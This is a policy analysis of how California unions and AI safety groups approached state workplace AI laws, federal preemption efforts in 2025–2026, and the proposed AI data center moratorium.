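McNerney and the unions first tried to restore the provisions they had lost. The version that the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026) heard on 10 June again banned predictions about workers' behavior and again let workers sue. Business groups complained that it undid many of the amendments to SB 7, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *Employment* (2026). The unions lost these provisions again over the summer.

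| | SB 7, July 2025 | SB 7 as passed | SB 947, June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice before the employer uses a system | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on predicting workers' behavior | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Formal appeal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Worker can sue | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Independent contractors covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty | $500 per violation | $500 flat | $500 per violation | $500 per violation |

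From 1 July 2027, SB 947 as enacted prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer can't use the system's output if the human can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a notice explaining what happened, and the employee can ask for a description of their own data.

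The human check in the enacted law is weaker than in the June version, which required "an independent investigation". The law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the data behind the software's output, or with other evidence such as personnel files. A manager could therefore meet the requirement by looking at the same timestamps the software had used and agreeing with it.

If the packer's software recommends firing her in August 2027 for missing her quota three times, and her manager confirms the misses in accurate scanner records before firing her, he has probably complied. The result should be different if two of those days fell during protected medical leave. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a similar example, in which software reports chronic absenteeism but a reviewer finds that the employee was on protected leave, so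 the employer can't use the output. The packer is protected against that kind of mistake but not against a quota that is too high, although a 2021 law already limits warehouse quotas that keep workers from taking breaks.

It is less clear whether the automatic warnings are themselves illegal. An employer that lets software alone issue a warning breaks the law if the warning counts as discipline, but SB 947 does not define discipline.

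The law protects contract workers better than SB 53 did. Its definition of employer includes labor contractors, so it covers warehouse workers employed by staffing agencies. It doesn't cover independent contractors, including the delivery drivers and nurses on staffing apps who were the unions' best examples. Uber and Lyft both registered opposition to the bill.

One clause shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that it used software for a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The TUC's draft shifts the burden similarly for discrimination claims. The California clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation" decision and does not mention firing, wording that looks like a leftover from when the bill covered gig workers. An employer's lawyer will surely raise the omission, but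 a court would probably ignore it.

In August the software trade association BSA thanked legislators for removing workers' right to sue from SB 947, but still objected that California already had two sets of regulations on automated tools at work. The bill partly addresses this by excusing employers who give the notice it requires from giving similar notices under most other state laws. Gonzalez admitted that SB 947 "should be a stronger bill".

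### The companion laws

The other bills shrank too. SB 951 originally required 90 days' notice when AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was fewer. The signed version adds information to the notices California already requires for mass layoffs, which generally means at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more. An insurer replacing 30 claims clerks with software would have had to give notice under the original bill, but not under the new law. Notices under the new law must identify the jobs and the technology, and must state at the top: "This notice is for a technology displacement." The state will publish summaries, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), so researchers will have some data on how often such layoffs happen.

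AB 1331 previously covered surveillance in all off-duty areas, including workers' homes and cars, but the law now deals with bathrooms. Employers may still require a badge to open a locked bathroom, as long as the badge can't record and contains no AI.

AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer an employee's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. Pillion's hospital would probably have to switch off its software when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless the exception for workplace safety applies. Penalties run up to $500 per violation. Employees cannot sue under the law directly, but another state statute may let them claim Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, according to the National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026).

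Individual unions had sponsored narrower measures, which the California Federation of Labor Unions lists in the same release:

- AB 1979, from the California Nurses Association, keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals.
- SB 928, from the California Faculty Association, stops the state university system from replacing faculty with AI.
- AB 2148, from the California Federation of Teachers, requires public school employees to be people.
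- AB 1609, from the Communications Workers of America, requires businesses to provide a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of a request.

### How the effort compares with SB 53

| | SB 53 | The unions' own bills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Union sponsors | None | The federation and the Teamsters on SB 7, SB 947, AB 1331 and AB 1883; the federation alone on SB 951 |
| Labor organizations on a late committee list | 3 of 56 names, September 2025 | 22 of 31 names for SB 947, June 2026 |
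| Letters to the governor | None known | A joint letter on SB 7, a joint letter in February 2026 and Shuler's letter that September |
| Public events | None known | The February news conference and the Labor Day gathering |
| Warnings about Newsom's political future | None known | Repeated |

No published figure appears to exist for what unions spent lobbying for each bill. Shuler said corporations had spent "millions of dollars" to defeat the 2026 bills but gave no breakdown.

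Most of this difference is unsurprising, because SB 53 already had three sponsors to do the work and any organization puts more into its own bill than into somebody else's. A fairer comparison is between signing a joint letter for SB 7 and registering support for SB 53, since signing took no more effort and unions could do both in the autumn of 2025. Nineteen unions and union councils signed the SB 7 letter, but only two of them, the federation and SEIU California, were on the September list of supporters for SB 53. The nurses, firefighters, machinists, school employees and autoworkers were among those that supported SB 7 but not SB 53. Since no union registered opposition to SB 53, they had no obvious objection to it and probably did not consider it their business.

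The unions that backed SB 53 were not simply those most active on AI. The ironworkers' district council supported SB 53 but is missing from the SB 7 letter and from the May and June lists for SB 947, although the state council of building trades was on the June list. SEIU California signed the SB 7 letter but is also missing from both SB 947 lists. The Teamsters, who co-sponsored the main workplace bills, did not register support for SB 53.

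The federation and Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, may have traded favors, but there is no clear evidence that they did. Wiener voted for SB 7 in committee in April 2025, months before the federation registered support for SB 53, and voted for SB 7 again in September. He also voted for SB 947 in committee in 2026. He is a Democrat who usually votes with labor on such bills, which is enough to explain his votes.

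### Whether AI safety groups supported the unions' bills

SB 53's three sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, did not sign the October 2025 letter for SB 7 and were not among SB 947's registered supporters in May or June 2026. The same is true of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047, and the Future of Life Institute.

These lists have the same limits as the ones for SB 53, and none of these groups appears on SB 947's lists of opponents either. Still, three labor organizations had registered support for SB 53, and these groups could have returned that support with about one letter.

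Groups that work on catastrophic risk may see firing and discipline as outside their field, just as the machinists may have seen training runs as outside theirs. Fear of making enemies is a less convincing explanation, because the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet had already fought SB 53. Economic Security California Action's absence is the most surprising, because the group works on economic policy and had objected to the market power of large technology firms.

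A few organizations supported both kinds of law. Oakland Privacy, which campaigns against surveillance, registered support for SB 53 and SB 947. It had criticized SB 53's weak protection for whistleblowers, so it may have cared more about the people working at AI companies than most of the other supporters did.

### The Teamsters and driverless vehicles

The Teamsters' campaign on driverless vehicles is the only one in which a California union argued for protecting people from being killed by AI. The union wants a human "safety operator" in autonomous trucks and taxis. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill requiring safety drivers, a veto that the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog criticized at the time. By early 2026 he had vetoed truck bills twice and the latest attempt had also failed, CalMatters reported.

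In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and Teamsters California demanded that the state suspend the company's license. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice president, combined the arguments about jobs and safety, telling Bomey that the "value proposition" of robotaxis was to get rid of the driver at the expense of public safety.

Autonomous-driving companies answer that human drivers kill and injure so many people that keeping them would be wrong once the technology is safer. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the truck company Aurora, said that trucking is "a very dangerous job" with "lots of health issues" and called the Teamsters' effort misguided.

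The reply works well against a ban but less well against a rule requiring a safety operator. The software would still drive, so the truck should crash no more often with a person in the cab than without one. But the operator would still be exposed to any remaining crashes and to the long hours that harm truckers' health. The operator's wages would also remove much of the savings that make companies want driverless trucks, so the rule would slow their spread. If the trucks are safer, people would die in the meantime because human drivers would stay on the road longer.

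Showing whether driverless vehicles are safer than human drivers requires comparing their crashes per mile on similar roads, and one collision in Santa Monica can't settle it. In 2024, Newsom also vetoed AB 3061, a bill on reporting collisions and "disengagements", when a human has to take over from the software. The veto made it harder for either side to prove its case.

The Teamsters would lose jobs to driverless trucks whether or not the trucks were safe. Their demand, as Bomey reports it, includes no crash rate at which trucks could run without an operator in the cab.

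## State frontier laws and federal preemption, 2025 and 2026

SB 53 and SB 947 both depend on California's power to regulate AI, and Congress could take that power away. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject. Both are called preemption. Since May 2025, members of Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws. Unions and AI safety groups opposed most of these attempts, separately at first and in joint letters from April 2026.

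### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to the budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI or automated decision systems for ten years. A later version tied federal broadband money to a state's compliance, according to the AFL-CIO's Union Label and Service Trades Department.

The preemption clause would have blocked both frontier laws and workplace AI laws, because it covered state laws about AI regardless of what triggered them or who enforced them. California's attorney general could not have fined a developer for skipping a safety test it had promised to run, and the labor commissioner could not have fined a warehouse for letting software fire a packer.

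On 18 June the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other labor bodies asked the Senate to remove the clause. The group included SAG-AFTRA, the AFT, SEIU, National Nurses United, and the ironworkers' and electricians' unions, whose members build data centers. They cited nurses scheduled by secret algorithms, performers whose likenesses companies steal, and warehouse workers whom employers monitor in bathrooms. They did not mention weapons or mass casualties, but they wrote that it was "difficult to predict" what AI systems would be capable of next year, let alone in ten years. Safety groups make the same argument, which applies to any harm that legislators have not yet seen.

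Encode and other safety groups also campaigned against the ban. The June letter came from "the undersigned unions", so the absence of safety groups does not mean the two sides refused to work together.

Near the end of the debate, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz offered a compromise that cut the ban to five years. Jody Calemine (2025), the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, told senators on 30 June that it was worse than the original in one important way, because it would also block common law claims, such as suits for negligence, that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies. This should have worried both unions and AI safety advocates, since a family that lost someone in a disaster caused by a frontier model would probably sue for negligence, and so might a pedestrian hit by a driverless truck.

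On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted with the majority after the compromise collapsed.

### The defense bill and the president's order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The AFL-CIO (2025) wrote to House members on 20 November and cited a Gallup poll in which 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. The federation was using the safety groups' central trade-off, slower progress in return for safety, to argue against preemption. Citing the poll does not mean it adopted that position, however, and the rest of the letter is about employers "slashing jobs and undermining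 workers' rights".

On 3 December the AFT, the Transport Workers Union and Working Partnerships USA, a community organization in Silicon Valley, sent their own letter. They wrote about lost longshore jobs, algorithmic firing and dangerous autonomous vehicles. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigns for rules on advanced AI, posted the letter on its website as "Labor Letter". The group did not sign it, but evidently thought a letter from unions alone would help the cause. Four days later, congressional negotiators released a defense bill without preemption.

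President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, has argued at each step that the administration cannot override state laws by itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

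Butler may be right about the law, but the administration still put pressure on states over both kinds of protection. In 2024 Colorado passed an act on AI used in important decisions, including hiring. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker one based on notices. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

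Utah's HB 286 was the frontier bill that came under pressure. It had the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told a Republican leader in the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in that chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

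### What the AFL-CIO asked for

The federation had already set out what it wanted instead. AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a statement of principles dated 15 October, lists eight priorities:

- stronger labor rights and collective bargaining
- limits on harmful uses of AI at work
- copyright and likeness protection
- worker training
- a voice for workers in AI research
- transparency and accountability
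- good practice when governments buy AI
- civil rights and democratic integrity

The principles do not mention frontier models, weapons or catastrophic risk, but three of their demands are related. AI systems "must be tested before and during use" to reduce dangers to workers and the public. Companies whose systems cause harm must be liable, with "significant financial penalties". Workers who report "harms and misuses" of AI must have whistleblower protection.

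The whistleblower demand covers far more people than SB 53, which protects mainly the safety staff of AI companies. A packer could use it to report that her scheduling software was injuring people. But a safety researcher who finds that an unreleased model can help make a pathogen has no harm or misuse to report yet. A legislator could draft the clause to cover her, though nothing in the principles suggests that the federation had her in mind. FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House* reports that Sen. Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, later sent a letter asking the White House to follow the principles. Their letter also concentrated on bargaining, training and transparency at work.

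Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime" at the National Press Club on 28 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) reports that she presented a survey of more than 1,200 workers, about half of whom said their employers already used AI.

| Question in the AFL-CIO survey | Share of workers |
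| --- | --- |
| A human, not a machine, should decide on hiring, firing and pay | 95% |
| Employers should tell workers if AI is monitoring them | 94% |
| Workers want transparency | 92% |
| Their employer has disclosed such monitoring | 7% |

All of these questions are about employers. The answers show that the workers surveyed and the federation's leaders care about the same things at work, but they don't show what either group thinks about frontier models.

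Shuler also described a worker who reported feeling ill, was told by an AI system to keep working or be fired, and died. She said that 5,070 people were killed at work in 2024. SB 53 counts casualties only within a single incident, and most of those 5,070 people presumably died alone or with a few others. A system that killed one worker a week for years would never count as a catastrophic risk under that law. A federation that judges danger by total deaths per year therefore has no particular reason to start with the largest models.

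The letter to Congress came out the same week. Elletson (2026) attributed it on 29 April to the AFL-CIO and 39 other groups. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) gives the full text. The institute, a think tank close to the unions, organized the letter with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups. The signatories attacked Trump's order and asked for federal rules that would be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that states could set stricter rules of their own.

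The AFL-CIO, the AFT, SEIU, the communications workers, the food and commercial workers and three other unions signed this letter alongside two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode. The Future of Life Institute added its name on 7 May. It was in effect a labor letter, covering discrimination, surveillance, privacy and workers' livelihoods without mentioning frontier models or catastrophic risk. By signing it, the safety groups did more than any of them had done for the unions' SB 7 the previous October, but they gave up little, because every signatory wanted states to keep their powers.

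The AFL-CIO's convention in June kept the same priorities. Shuler told Eleanor Mueller of Semafor that state legislatures were "where the game is", because little was happening in Washington. She also accused AI companies of "an all-out quest to take over our society". She meant the companies and their profits, though a safety group using the same phrase might mean the AI systems.

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 30 October, in The Next Web article *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, that the federation was writing its own AI bill. It is unclear whether the bill will address frontier models. The best indication is *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which the Economic Policy Institute published with the AFL-CIO's technology institute on 30 November. The report, the second in a series on federal policy after one on unemployment insurance,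 calls for bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form unions. A bill along those lines would not regulate frontier AI development.

The federation could add a frontier clause if it wanted one. In the poll that Stanciuc described, of about 1,000 likely voters, 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio supported government safety testing before companies release AI models. The pollster is a Republican firm and did not state in its memo who paid for the work. Still, the results suggest that the AFL-CIO would not lose much support among voters by adding such a clause. If the bill comes out without one, the federation probably doesn't regard frontier safety as its job.

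### The June 2026 letter about bioweapons

On 4 June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, though states could still have regulated how it is deployed. In return, the draft would have required transparency from the largest developers and let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write rules on audits.

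One safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions responded "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the industry.

On 18 June more than 130 organizations asked Congress to reject the draft in a letter organized by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories included the AFT, SEIU, the communications workers, the public employees' union AFSCME and the Writers Guild of America West. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also signed, as did Economic Security California Action, one of SB 53's sponsors.

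They mainly argued that development can't be separated from deployment. If a state forbids a model to explain how to build a bioweapon, they wrote, the developer can comply only by training the model differently, so it will claim the state is regulating development. The developer might not need to win in court, because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop the case rather than fight for years.

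This argument is strong when applied to rules about what a model may say, but weaker when applied to the unions' own laws. SB 947 requires a manager to check a dismissal, which an employer can do without retraining a model. A company could still sue, but its case would be poor. The unions that signed were therefore defending frontier and consumer laws more than their own.

The letter is also the clearest case of unions signing a text about catastrophic risk after SAG-AFTRA's letter on SB 1047. The signatories warned that AI was "sharpening the tools" for cyberattacks on infrastructure and for chemical and biological weapons, and complained that the draft would not require any company to keep a dangerous product off the market. But the letter also covers deepfakes, chatbots that harm children, and biased lending, and an organization could have signed because of one of those other issues. Encode,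 Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Future of Life Institute did not sign. Neither did the AFL-CIO, but it had put out its own statement against the draft, which the AFT release mentions, so its absence is weak evidence about its views.

The technology industry argues for preemption on the grounds that 50 sets of rules would be confusing and expensive. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue, and it depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly companies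 would adopt AI.

Demand Progress and its allies replied that the few state laws with real duties had been written to match one another. Their argument has merit for frontier laws. Utah's bill shared SB 53's computing threshold, revenue test and reporting deadline, so a developer could have written one safety plan for both states. The industry's complaint is more convincing for workplace laws, since a national employer already faces different rules on automated decisions in California, Colorado and New York City.

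### The frontier laws after SB 53

Two states followed California with frontier laws of their own, and California legislators proposed two related measures:

- New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 is, like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a transparency law for frontier developers.
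- California's SB 813, as Sen. McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The developer of a certified model could then have used the certificate as a defense if somebody sued over an injury.
- California's AB 1405 would make AI auditors enroll with the state and follow standards of conduct. It puts duties on the auditors, not on the developers, so it could matter as much for hiring software as for frontier models.

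It is unclear which unions, if any, formally supported these four measures. Shuler listed New York, Illinois and Massachusetts as states where the federation had sent members to press their legislators on AI, but she did not name any bills and was probably referring to workplace bills. The unions that signed the June letter were defending the RAISE Act and SB 315 from Congress, but this does not show that they helped pass either.

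Of these bills, unions would have the most reason to oppose SB 813. The AFL-CIO's principles call for companies to be liable when their systems cause harm, and Calemine had attacked the Blackburn and Cruz compromise for weakening people's right to sue. SB 813's certificate, which would protect developers in court, has some of the same effect, though supporters could answer that developers would have to meet safety standards to earn it. McNerney also wrote SB 7 and SB 947, so a union that fought SB 813 would have been opposing its main ally in the state Senate.

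### How a federal bargain could divide the two camps

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It exempts rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and general laws that also apply to AI.

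| Federal attempt | Labor opposition | Joint letter with safety groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year ban in the budget bill, 2025 | AFL-CIO and 32 other labor bodies | None known |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | AFL-CIO; AFT and Transport Workers Union | None known, but Americans for Responsible Innovation posted the AFT's letter |
| Executive order and White House framework, December 2025 to March 2026 | AFL-CIO, AFT, SEIU and others | Yes, April 2026, with Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation |
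| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | AFL-CIO, AFT, SEIU, flight attendants and others | Yes, with the Alliance for Secure AI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Unclear | None known |

The 2025 ban united the two camps by threatening them equally, but the FRONTIER Act would treat their laws differently. SB 947 should survive, because it regulates employers as users of AI. Frontier laws are much more exposed to preemption, because the three areas in section 9(b) are the core of SB 53 and of Utah's failed bill. The word "new" might protect laws already in force, and SB 53's whistleblower clauses fall outside the three areas on their face. But a state probably couldn't strengthen its frontier law later, for instance by adding the outside audits that California dropped from SB 53.

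Unions could decide that the bill does them no harm and work on other issues. Safety groups would have a harder choice. They might accept the loss of state frontier laws in exchange for a stricter federal law, because it would cover every developer. If they did, they would have little reason to fight a broader ban that also covered workplace laws.

Even with this narrow version, unions worry about who counts as a developer. A large retailer that trained its own frontier model and used it to set warehouse quotas would be both a developer and an employer. A state quota law should survive preemption because it regulates the retailer as an employer. But the retailer might argue that the law forces it to change its model, as the signatories of the June letter predicted companies would.

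Congress could also make the opposite bargain and give workers something in return for broad preemption. The White House framework already proposed some of this. Union leaders disliked its call to overturn state AI laws and speed up permits for data centers, but its proposal to protect people's names, images and likenesses could help unions that represent performers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). Congress could add retraining, longer unemployment benefits or mandatory reports of AI layoffs, drawing on bills that CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* listed in October. A union whose members expect to lose their jobs might reasonably accept the loss of California's power to fine AI developers such as OpenAI in return for a year of unemployment benefits.

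Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, suggested a third division of authority on 1 December. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He does not mention workplace laws, but they would fit more easily on the states' side. He also opposes any three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

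The FRONTIER Act may not pass in its July form. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn section 9(b) into a floor, letting more protective state laws stand, as the AFL-CIO and the safety groups had asked in April. She has not released the full text. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. If the federal act required yearly audits but gave developers 30 days to report an incident, a state law with a 15-day deadline and no audits would be stricter on reporting but laxer on audits, and a developer could ask a court to strike it down.

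## The split over a data center moratorium, 2026

Preemption united most unions because it threatened all of them, but a bill to stop AI data center construction divided them. Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D-N.Y.) announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. The nurses' and professors' unions endorsed it, while the electricians' union asked its members to lobby against it.

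On the day the bill was announced, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave it little chance of passing either house. But it is a useful test of what unions would give up to slow AI, because some of their members would lose work as soon as it took effect.

### What the bill would stop

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, even at sites already under construction. Existing data centers could keep running.

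A site counts as an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that take at least 20 kilowatts each. This second test does not mention AI, so it could cover a large supercomputer used only for weather forecasting. The definition includes server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade. If it did not, companies could increase computing in the same buildings every year.

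The bill would also ban exports of AI chips and servers to any country without comparable safeguards. Probably no country has them all, so the ban would cover almost the whole world. This partly answers the objection that companies would build data centers abroad instead, though the ban could not stop other countries from making their own chips.

The bill sets no fine for breaking the construction ban. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and hold up later permits. The secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on each data center, including how many temporary and permanent jobs it had created.

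### The safeguards that would end the ban

The ban would last until Congress passed laws ensuring three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
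- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. The local community can reject them, and they create union jobs under project labor agreements, in which a builder and the unions settle terms for a whole site in advance.

One of the new laws would also have to end the ban expressly. But Congress could repeal the ban at any time without passing any of the safeguards, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

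The conditions therefore address frontier safety, but only loosely. Federal approval before release is stricter than anything in SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish their own plans. However, the approval condition has no computing threshold and does not cover training, theft or a company's internal use of its models. A developer would not need approval for a model that could help design a pathogen if it used the model only in its own laboratories. The bill also does not define "artificial intelligence products", so a café's scheduling app might need approval.

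The bill's findings are much closer to the arguments of AI safety groups. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity, the 2023 open letter that asked labs to stop training their largest models for six months, and a later call to ban superintelligence. At the launch, Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

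Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez did not introduce the House version until 24 June, with nine cosponsors. Her office's summary, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces "the future of humanity", the phrase used in the March summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), with "long-term economic and social stability". The change may mean little, because she still spoke of AI's "existential harm" in the June release.

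### What the union leaders asked for in April

On 16 April Sanders held a press conference on Capitol Hill with the heads of several large unions and the AFL-CIO. He opened it by calling for a data center moratorium, but most of the speakers asked for something else.

| Speaker | What the speaker asked for | Position on a data center moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liz Shuler, AFL-CIO | AI protections in union contracts and broad federal safeguards | Rejected it in June |
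| Shawn Fain, United Auto Workers (UAW) | A fair share of the profits and a 32-hour week | No known endorsement |
| Randi Weingarten, AFT | National rules, so that unions need not bargain over AI contract by contract | Declined to support it in May |
| Becky Pringle, National Education Association | No specific demand in the published reports; she said robots cannot replace teachers | No known endorsement |
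| Sara Nelson, Association of Flight Attendants | No "step forward until regulation is in place" | Wanted a slowdown |
| Jamie Brown, National Nurses United | Limits on data centers and on AI in hospitals | Endorsed the bill |

Fain compared AI with NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that he said had destroyed millions of jobs on a false promise of shared prosperity, according to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. He also wanted workers to have the right to negotiate over AI's effect on their jobs, according to The Development Docket (2026). Only two leaders at the event, Nelson and Brown, explicitly backed a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

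The published accounts contain no remarks from the union leaders about weapons or mass casualties. Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", but Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* quotes her describing it as a worker's issue. Weingarten came closest to a safety argument when she said that the human being must be "in charge of society, not a robot, and not a chatbot". Her words could describe a loss of control over AI, but the AFT account connects them to Melania Trump's appearance with a humanoid robot and to the skills that machines lack.

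The following month, Weingarten told reporters, "We did not call for the moratorium," and said the AFT was deferring to the AFL-CIO. Her December call for a pause on dangerous frontier development was a different demand.

### Why the nurses and professors backed it

National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, endorsed the Senate bill within weeks. The union says in its fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), that the bill "would enact a pause on A.I. development" by stopping new data centers. This made it the clearest union supporter of slowing AI itself in the spring of 2026.

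The nurses' reasons were mostly about hospitals. They said employers were introducing untested tools for staffing, patient monitoring and care plans, and using them to replace nurses' judgment. At least 15 hospital systems used software from the data analysis company Palantir, which the union said managed 21% of hospital beds. The nurses had won limits on such tools in some contracts and wanted time to put the same protections into law. They also objected to data centers' pollution, water use and effect on electricity bills. The fact sheet repeats the sponsors' phrase about the future of humanity but does not explain how a model might threaten it.

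The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), an affiliate of the AFT, cited layoffs, unreliable output, the theft of academics' work and the power of a few technology companies. It also rejected "the false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology". Shuler had called the same dispute a false choice in April and concluded that the country could have both data centers and protections without a ban.

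The flight attendants' position is less clear. Bloomberg Law reported on 17 June that their union had not formally endorsed the bill, but in August Truthout (2026) listed it among the bill's backers. The union may have endorsed the bill in between, or Truthout may have relied on Nelson's remarks. Nelson wanted rules against employers using AI to watch or replace workers, and thought the industry had to slow down to allow time for them.

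### What the building trades would lose

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU) represents more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. Data centers make up only 2.3% of American construction spending, but that work is concentrated in a few places. AP's *In the PR battle for AI data centers, tech giants got* (2026) reported officials' estimates that data centers provide at least 40% of union construction hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of the hours worked by an electricians' local in Washington, D.C.

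If union construction workers around Columbus lost 40% of their hours, that would be equivalent to losing 400 full-time jobs for every 1,000 workers, unless other projects hired them. The bill offers no compensation to workers who lose their jobs. Todd Vachon, who directs a labor education program at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that such workers live on unemployment benefits until the benefits run out.

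Job losses from a moratorium would extend beyond the data center sites. Data centers need power plants, and a boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years now has a class of more than 200. *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026), by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), notes that the union's members also make transformers, switchgear and batteries in factories. In May the IBEW urged its roughly 900,000 members to ask Congress to oppose any ban on data center construction and to support strong labor standards.

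Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told AP that data centers "would still be getting built" if his members refused to build them. That is a good reason for one union not to boycott the work, since nonunion crews would probably do it. But it isn't a reason to oppose the bill, which would stop union and nonunion crews alike.

Supporters' best reply is that the jobs are temporary. Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, said a short burst of good union jobs was not worth the loss of many long-term ones. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* adds that electricians often travel from project to project, so the jobs may not go to local people. Jason Shedlock, who heads the building trades' council in Maine, finds the complaint about temporary jobs insulting. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he said in E&E News' *Unions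 flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

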